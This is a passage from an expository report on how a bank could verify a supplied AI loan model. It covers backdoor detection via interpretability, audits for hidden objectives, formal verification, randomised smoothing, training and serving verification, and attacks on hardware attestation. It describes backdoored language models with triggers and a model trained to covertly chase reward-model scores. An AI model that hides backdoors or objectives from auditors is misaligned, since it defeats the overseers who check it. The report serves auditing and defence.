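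*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern, or "feature", and each *h* measures how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the *h* values are zero for any one input. Researchers can then check which features become active when the trigger appears.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this tool on language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models had a harmless backdoor. One three-word phrase made them continue English text in French, and another made them continue it in German. The researchers first looked for features that detected the phrases. They then switched features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and switched them on in ordinary text to see whether the language changed.

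In one layer of the larger model, the best features for detecting the French and German triggers both scored 0.946, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Yet activating a French feature caused up to 95 per cent of ordinary English prompts to continue in French, while the best German feature worked for only 7 per cent. The team suggests that this is because the models had seen too little German in training. Features from the running total that each layer passes to the next could sometimes suppress the backdoor, but features from individual components of a layer rarely could, even when they detected the trigger reliably.

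So if the bank found a feature that switched on for every fraudulent application, it could use that feature as an alarm, but it couldn't assume that deleting the feature would remove the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues also knew both triggers from the start, so they could find the relevant features far more easily than a buyer could.

Comparing a model with its original can also help here. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences in activity between a small language model and a backdoored version of it. The best feature never switched on without the trigger, but it caught only 25 per cent of the triggered samples, the most that the scoring allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, which is 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger.

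### Auditors who did not know what to look for

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether people could find a hidden aim in a language model without being told what it was. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from the automatic scoring systems used in training, even where those systems rewarded bad answers. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim within three days. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

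The result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. A bank that could get only one of the two couldn't tell from this experiment which to request. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need white-box access. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would cause a failure, train the model a little further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and trace a failure to its cause. An auditor with white-box access can also do everything that is possible from outside, so the access can only add to the evidence.

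The newer experiments support much of this argument, since Microsoft's scanner and the probes all need access to the model's internals. They also show that access alone is not enough, because Hughes and colleagues had all the weights and their three guided searches still failed. Some useful work is possible with less access. For example, Purdue's team ran BAIT on three closed OpenAI models through the company's programming interface.

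Haselhorst and colleagues have since tried to automate more of the search for unknown behaviour. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The team then gives both models many new prompts and looks for those that make their activity differ most.

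One test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user gushed about the series. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average ordinary prompt. Near misses scored 3.7, still high enough to give a clue to the subject. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, where prompts with the trigger scored 7.0 and near misses scored 3.7.

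The method can work only if some of the new prompts come close to the hidden behaviour. The team had a language model write 5,180 prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but also specified by hand a few groups of prompts near the triggers. The team argues that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure string of characters.

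### How unreadable networks are

Researchers have usually assumed that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are hard to interpret because each mixes several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate those concepts. Two publications from late 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

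These findings weaken the claim that networks are unreadable in principle, but they don't yet give a buyer a way to check a whole model. If a model had a million neurons and 90 per cent had a clear main function, 100,000 would remain unclear. An inspector would also have to work out what the clear ones do in combination. For example, a loan model could have one neuron that responds to large debts and another that responds to a certain postcode. An inspector could understand both and still miss a rule that connects them.

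Developers can also train a model to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so researchers can follow a calculation from start to finish. For example, they traced how a model remembers whether a quotation began with a single or double mark and closes it with the same one. For simple tasks like this, the part of the network involved was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

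Sparse models make Rudin's preference for readable models a little more practical for language, which no short list of rules could handle. But they take far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and researchers have traced only very simple tasks in them. A bank could not buy a leading chatbot built this way. A loan model is much smaller, so the bank could more realistically ask for a readable one.

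### What a partial reading can miss

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activity, and the part it leaves out can contain a backdoor, so even a good explanation of most of a network may miss it. When Antoun and colleagues replaced a model's activity with the autoencoder's approximation, the backdoor sometimes stopped working before they had switched off any feature. They therefore counted an experiment only if the trigger still changed the language at least half the time after the replacement. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could not make this check, and might study a version of the model in which the backdoor no longer worked.

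Earlier work that Antoun and colleagues cite traced the French trigger's signal through the middle layers of the same models and found that it took a form that ordinary language probes missed. Someone who relied on such a probe would have seen no sign of French there, although the model was about to switch to it.

A bank can test its inspectors the way it would test a red team, by planting backdoors in copies of the loan model and counting how many the inspectors find. It should vary the triggers and hide the number of clean copies from the inspectors.

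## Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour

Testing and inspection both leave inputs that nobody has checked. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once, because it reasons from the model's weights about a whole set of inputs. The statement to prove has the form

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

For the loan model, *X* might contain every application with no income and debts above $50,000, and *Y* might contain only refusals. If somebody proves the statement, no application in *X* can lead to an approval, even one with a trigger that no tester would have found. The proof does not cover applications outside *X*.

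### Bounding a calculation by hand

The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with an interval. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let *a* lie in [0.4, 0.6] and *b* in [0.1, 0.3].

1. Doubling *a* gives [0.8, 1.2].
2. The difference 2*a* − *b* is smallest at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and largest at 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
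3. Every number in that range is positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1].

These three lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs. A computer can do the same kind of arithmetic for every unit of a large network, layer by layer.

However, intervals do not record how numbers are related. The difference *a* − *a* is always 0, but subtracting [0.4, 0.6] from itself gives [−0.2, 0.2], because the method treats the two copies of *a* as if they could differ. In a deep network, each input reaches later units by many routes, so the excess width accumulates. The bounds are still correct, but they may be too wide to be useful. If a risk score actually stays between 60 and 70 but the intervals give 20 to 110, the bank cannot use them to prove that the score stays above 50.

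Splitting the inputs into cases tightens the bounds. Splitting the range [0.4, 0.6] for *a* in half gives bounds of [−0.1, 0.1] on *a* − *a* in each half, and splitting it into ten slices gives [−0.02, 0.02] in each slice. But the number of cases multiplies with each further input, so splitting each of a loan form's 20 fields into ten slices again produces 10^20 combinations.

A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can also split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs 0. Within each case the calculation is linear, and standard methods can solve it exactly. With *n* undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^*n* cases, which is about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Modern verifiers reduce the work by keeping each bound as a formula in the inputs, so that *a* − *a* cancels, and by splitting only where the bounds are still too loose.

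### Exact verification since 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that exact verification could work on networks of practical use. It handled 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden units. The 45 networks were prototypes of a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each takes in distances, angles and speeds and outputs one of five instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad instruction between the tested cases.

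Reluplex searches for an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. If it finds one, engineers have a concrete failure to study. If it rules out every case, the property holds. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving one version of this property took about eight hours of computing. A harder property took 110 hours on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. One search found an input for which a network's output contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace.

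Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the tools now get less than two minutes for each property of the collision-avoidance networks. The other networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
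|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable instructions over ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same label under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixels change |

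These are the sizes the tools attempted, and no tool solved every problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate partly reflects the choice of problems, since contestants vote on which ones enter the main track.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain multiplications and other steps that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make proofs feasible, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. A language model with 13 billion parameters is roughly 170,000 times as large as these vision transformers.

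Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the correct answer. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57 per cent correctly, and a verifier could prove that the correct answer would withstand such changes for only 35 per cent.

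### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, a leading tool, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. They deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. They also include some problems whose answers they already know, to catch any tool that "proves" something false.

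Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them at nearly every step. For inputs near the border between two answers, the network the computer runs can therefore give a different answer from the exact version that was analysed. Katz and colleagues warned in 2017 that, because of rounding, their verifier Reluplex did not guarantee correct results.

A bank can avoid trusting a large verifier if the verifier also outputs its proof, which a much smaller program can then check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, a buyer who is told that a tool has verified a model usually has to trust the tool.

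### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for networks that are far too large for exact verification, because it uses only the model's answers. It builds on the defence of averaging a model's answers to noisy copies of an input, and adds a calculation of how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
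2. Run the model on each copy and count the answers.
3. From the counts, estimate a lower limit *p*_A on the chance of the most common answer and an upper limit *p*_B on the chance of any other answer.
4. Return the most common answer together with a radius *R* within which it cannot change.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, use the version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. Its radius is

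*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula works because moving the picture by a distance *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by *d*. If *d* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the counts cannot change much. At worst, the chance of the leading answer falls from *p*_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ). In the example, this worst-case chance stays above 50 per cent until *d* reaches 1.16.

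Nobody knows *p*_A exactly, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the rule of three *p*_A is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. Doubling the radius without adding more noise would take about 1.8 million copies, all getting the same answer. Adding more noise also increases the radius but reduces accuracy.

Szyller (2026) calls randomised smoothing "empirical" in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, while Jin and colleagues class it as certification with a failure probability that the user chooses. Jin and colleagues' description is more accurate, because the formula is a theorem and only the counts are estimates. Smoothing certifies the averaged answer, not the supplier's model by itself, so the theorem that obstructs robustness certificates for black-box models does not apply. However, smoothing guarantees only that the averaged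 answer stays the same, even if that answer was wrong for the original picture.

### What the radius means for pictures and for text

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. A radius of 1.16 allows every number to change by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps computers usually use to store brightness. An attacker could also concentrate the change in a single pixel. Changing one of its colours from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1, which is within the radius, but turning a black pixel white is a distance of 1.73, which is outside it.

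Szyller notes that certified radii are still tiny for complex tasks and do not cover rotations or colour shifts. Rotating a photograph of a dog by a few degrees greatly changes thousands of pixels, though any person would still see the dog. Verifiers can work with camera movements directly, but one VNN-COMP benchmark of this kind covers movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Text has no obvious counterpart to this radius, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.003. Counting changed words does not help much, because removing the single word "not" from a contract can reverse its meaning, and a good paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if it changes every word.

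Models represent text as lists of numbers, and researchers can measure the distance between these lists. One VNN-COMP benchmark takes this approach with small networks that screen messages to a chatbot, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot. Its designers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each sentence, converted them into points with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the much larger model that converts sentences into points, and a paraphrase the designers did not think of may lie outside the box.

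*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. In 20 of 50 tests, the method certified that GPT-2's most likely next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the input moved within a radius of 0.002. These certificates are weaker than strict proofs because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers checked against samples. Even a strict proof would be hard to interpret, since there may be no other sentence within such a small radius.

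### Properties that nobody can write down

A loan model is easier to reason about than a chatbot because its inputs are mostly quantities with a clear meaning. A bank could try to prove that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. The verifier would compare two copies of the network, a kind of comparison that VNN-COMP's problem format has supported since 2026. The bank would need the model's weights, or a supplier willing to produce a proof that the bank could check.

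"The model makes fair loan decisions" is much harder to turn into a formula. The bank could prove that changing the recorded sex of an applicant never changes the decision, but the model might infer sex from the applicant's occupation. The bank could instead require equal approval rates for two groups. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in the other group would. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would break this rule. To approve 70 in each group, the bank would have to refuse at least ten good borrowers in the first group and lend to at least ten people in the second who would default. People disagree about which rule is fair, and a proof can't settle that.

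Even engineers with a narrow, well-understood task can specify the wrong property. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the lowest-rated instruction when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Using Reluplex, they found 35 networks in which it could be. They later decided this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. Here the property was too strict, which only wasted time. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because a model can satisfy it and still do harm.

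The property people most want from chatbots is harmless answers. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts outside the conversation. Developers could replace "harmless" with something measurable, such as the absence of certain words, but a system optimised to satisfy that measure may produce answers that meet it and still hurt people.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

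Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof from a model's outputs to their effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

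For a self-driving car, the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification might set a maximum probability of a collision. Because the specification applies to the car as a whole, engineers would not have to define correct pedestrian recognition. They could check each plan the AI produced and let the car act only on plans that passed. This would not require them to understand the AI, so it would suit a user with only black-box access.

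Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in highly capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Their proposal also lets engineers account for errors in the world model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in 1,000, this minimum probability falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

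Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the parachute, the terrain or the electronics. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software. If half of all missions fail, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

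Dickson also considers a DNA-printing machine with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. Such a proof would require predicting how new genetic material affects the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A commenter on the essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This is far more feasible because engineers can list the forbidden sequences, but the machine might still print a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

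In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that somebody must still show that a world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is weak, because a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs to predict only one.

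The critics are right about general-purpose chatbots, because nobody has an adequate specification or world model for them, or a verifier that can handle their size. Their objections are weaker against narrow guarantees, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a proof that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

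In November 2025 the programme dropped a plan to train specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

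The first applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme are now in cybersecurity. On the programme's page, ARIA invited bids until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and from others that would attack them. It also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems. The programme now puts more effort into using AI to produce verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this aim but does not regard it as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

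### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems in 2026. People do not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues say this checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. If AI also makes proofs about software much cheaper, banks could ask for them where they now accept tests, such as for the program that reads loan applications.

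AI can also help build the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It settled 3,108 problems and came second in the 2026 VNN-COMP, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

Some properties have short proofs that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, engineers can show that a controller keeps a power grid stable by finding a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls as the grid settles. An AI could search for a formula for this quantity, and a verifier would only have to confirm that the quantity falls from every permitted state.

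However, making proofs easier to find does not help when the claim is false. Most neural networks have adversarial examples, so they cannot be proved robust, and a better prover would only find the counterexamples sooner. Skill at proving theorems also may not carry over to large networks. Mathematicians look for a pattern that settles infinitely many cases at once, but a network's weights may contain no such pattern, and the verifier may have to work through an enormous number of cases.

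People must still decide what to prove. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to examine with particular care. A bank that received a thousand proofs about its loan model would need to read a thousand statements and judge whether together they covered what it cared about. Ammann adds that anyone who receives a proof from somebody else needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. If the supplier proves a property of one set of weights and then runs another, the proof does not protect the bank.

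## Verifying which model was trained and which one is running

Before relying on any test, scan or proof, the bank needs to know whether its file is the one the supplier released, whether the supplier trained the model as it claims, and, if the supplier runs the model, whether it uses the same weights for today's decisions. These questions need separate answers. The bank may have the genuine file even if the supplier misdescribed the training, and a supplier that described the training truthfully may still run a cheaper model.

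### Whether the file is the one the supplier released

The digital signatures that software companies put on updates work equally well for model files. The supplier signs the file's hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

1. The supplier computes the hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key.
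2. The bank downloads the file and the signature, and computes the hash itself.
3. The bank uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

If the check succeeds, the file is the one the holder of the secret key signed, so nobody swapped or damaged it on the way. The bank must get the public key from somewhere other than the download site, because an attacker who could replace the file there could replace the key too. The check also doesn't protect the bank if somebody steals the secret key.

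A signature proves a model's identity but not that the model behaves well. If an employee planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data before the supplier signed the finished model, the signature would still be valid.

A model file can do harm before the model makes any decisions, because some formats can contain programs that run when a user opens the file. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, cite a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models of this kind and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. A signature on such a file would only identify its publisher, who may be the attacker. The bank can avoid the problem by accepting only formats that store numbers and cannot contain code.

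Suppliers can also provide a component list, sometimes called a bill of materials. It names the model they started from, the datasets and the software libraries, ideally with a version and a hash for each. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a popular public model, the bank can check whether its loan model was built from that model. Like the ingredient label that McGraw proposes, the list is only as reliable as the supplier that writes it. A dataset's hash lets an auditor confirm that the supplier has handed over the dataset it listed, but not that the supplier trained the model on it. If the supplier signs the list and an entry turns out to be false, the bank at least has evidence that the supplier made the claim.

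### Whether the supplier trained it as claimed

Anyone who has the weights at the start of a short stretch of training, and the examples used in it, can check that stretch by repeating its few steps and comparing the resulting weights, which should match apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the entire training run and comparing the final weights does not work. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, and both results are equally valid.

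In an earlier method called proof of learning, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between, and a verifier reruns the training for some of those intervals. According to Nguyen and colleagues, other researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could construct records that pass this check with less work than honest training takes.

SciCheck makes the trainer commit to the record before knowing which parts the verifier will examine:

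1. The trainer publishes a plan that fixes the data, the network's layout and the training settings.
2. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes one hash that covers all the weights saved during that pass. Altering any of them later would no longer match the hash.
3. A random draw that nobody could have predicted picks *k* stretches.
4. The verifier reruns those stretches and compares the results with the saved weights.

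If the trainer faked a share *s* of the stretches, and the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run, the verifier catches the fraud with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer who faked a tenth of the run, the verifier must rerun 29 stretches. If the trainer faked a hundredth, the verifier must rerun 299, which again fits the rule of three. A trainer who tampers with only a few steps will probably go undetected.

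Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fraud without rerunning anything, by looking for odd patterns in statistics recorded during training. This method caught strong tampering but missed invented runs that copied the statistics of real ones. They tested the combined system on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and it rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs.

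The spot-checks took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the verifier also has to train a reference model, which brings the total cost to between 1.5 and 2.3 times the cost of one retraining. If that ratio held for GPT-4, which cost $63 million according to the Berryville report, verification would cost roughly $95 million to $145 million. The cost might be acceptable for a loan model, where the harder problem is that the verifier needs training data the supplier wants to keep secret. The bank would probably have to appoint an auditor whom both sides trust.

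A valid record shows that the stated procedure and data produced these weights, but not that the data was genuine. A model trained faithfully on forged loan records would still pass verification. The record also has to establish where the random numbers used in training came from, since some backdoors can be planted by altering only those numbers.

### What it means to serve the right model

A supplier that runs the model itself has a motive to cheat, because a smaller or more coarsely rounded model costs less to run. Zhou and colleagues, who reviewed 120 studies of language models sold as online services in November 2026, give a definition of what the customer should receive. They call it service integrity. Let *M\** be the model in the contract and *S* the service that actually answers. For every input *x* that the customer sends, two conditions must hold:

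*D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ ε

*c*(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*)).

In the first condition, *D* measures how far the service's range of possible answers differs from the contracted model's, and ε allows for harmless differences between machines. In the second, *c* is the amount billed, τ(*x*) is the number of tokens the service used, and π is the published price. Secretly substituting a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and overstating the token count breaks the second. Overstated counts are a particular concern when a model "reasons" before answering, because customers pay for tokens they never see.

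Researchers have paid little attention to verifying which model was trained and which one is running. Zhou and colleagues found that 44.2 per cent of the studies they reviewed dealt with behavioural integrity, mainly whether attackers can make a model break its rules. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together accounted for 13.3 per cent, and only seven studies dealt with service integrity. The imbalance in the literature may well be larger, because the team sampled the large body of work on behavioural integrity but tried to cover the other topics fully.

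### Hardware attestation

Some processors can report which software they are running. They keep the software and its data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory they encrypt so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Attestation then works as follows:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret into each processor and certifies a signing key that comes from it.
2. When the protected software starts, the processor computes its hash.
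3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash.
4. The bank checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the hash against the one it expects.

If the hash covers only the program that loads the weights, the supplier could give that program different weights. The program therefore has to check the weights, for instance against the hash that the supplier signed at release. Someone independent should also read the program, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is harmless.

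Confidential computing now reduces performance only modestly when it is carefully configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With careful configuration, the protection reduced output by about 1 to 3 per cent. The reduction was 30 to 40 per cent with unadapted standard software, and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight chips. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably has an interest in the result. They did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

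In 2025 researchers showed that hardware attestation can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that still had fully trusted, up-to-date status. With the key they could sign false reports, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection. Battering RAM, a second attack disclosed in 2025, also exploits the way these processors encrypt memory.

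Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to prevent such physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it cannot fix the encryption in current processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) also considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Designers of newer systems often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest properties of generative models, leaves them out of its threat model.

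Sakurai proposes checking who has custody of the machine. A cloud company would sign the identity number of every processor in its data centres, and the bank would compare that number with the one in the attestation. This adds only a few milliseconds. An attestation forged with a key stolen from another machine would fail this check, because the maker's certificate ties each key to its own processor. But the method assumes that the cloud company is honest and guards the machine well.

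Attestation gives the bank useful evidence against a secret swap of the loan model if the supplier rents machines from a large cloud company, because the supplier's staff cannot easily reach the hardware. The evidence is weaker if the supplier owns the machines, because the supplier is then best placed to attach the device.

Physical security does not stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The keys that sign those processors' attestations are derived from this secret. A bank that relies on attestation should therefore ask which processor the supplier uses as well as who guards it.

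### Zero-knowledge proofs of each answer

Cryptography can also link an answer to a model without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For the loan model it would work like this:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short string that reveals nothing about them but fits no other set of weights that the supplier could feasibly find.
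2. The bank sends an application.
3. The supplier returns the decision, together with a proof that the committed weights give this decision for this application.
4. The bank checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Unlike attestation, this protects the bank even if the supplier owns the machine and has taken it apart. The drawback is that proofs take a lot of work to produce. The largest example in the review by Zhou and colleagues, zkLLM, handles models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes just under 15 minutes per proof. At that rate, proving 100,000 decisions a year would require three such systems running day and night. A loan model is usually far smaller, so its proofs should be quicker, but a chatbot that needed 15 minutes to prove each reply would be of little use.

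The bank could reduce the work by waiting until it has received the decisions, then asking for proofs of a few chosen at random. A supplier that used a cheaper model could not prove any decision on which the two models differ. If one decision in 20 differed, 59 random requests would expose the swap with 95 per cent probability. Random requests would probably miss a supplier that changed the decisions on only a handful of large loans, so the bank should ask for a proof of every large loan decision.

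Methods that need less computation give weaker evidence. With TOPLOC, the provider records compact hashes of the model's internal activity, which a verifier can use to detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. CoIn checks the number of hidden reasoning tokens on a bill, and it detected up to 94.7 per cent of the fraud in its tests. Both methods require the provider to take part.

All of these methods verify that a calculation was performed as claimed, not that its result is sound. If the committed model contains a backdoor, the supplier can still produce a valid proof that the model approved a fraudulent loan.

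### When a certified claim does not hold in practice

A supplier can also use a zero-knowledge proof to certify a general claim, such as "this secret model is 99 per cent accurate on the auditor's data". The cryptography guarantees that the supplier calculated the figure correctly, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the figure can still be almost worthless.

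One attack works when the supplier sees the audit data before committing to a model. The supplier fabricates training data to suit the audit, then trains on it by the agreed procedure. Every cryptographic check succeeds because the supplier did train the committed model in the stated way. In one experiment, the model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. Similar attacks worked on certificates of fairness and of differential privacy. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the forgery.

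Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to the attack and three resisted it. The procedures for the other three were not described fully enough to judge, but these schemes would be vulnerable with public audit data, which their papers suggest using.

To prevent this, the supplier should commit to the model before the auditor chooses test data that is independent of the model and its training data. The bank can use past loans that the supplier has never seen, but it should not reuse them to test next year's model if this year's audit revealed them to the supplier.

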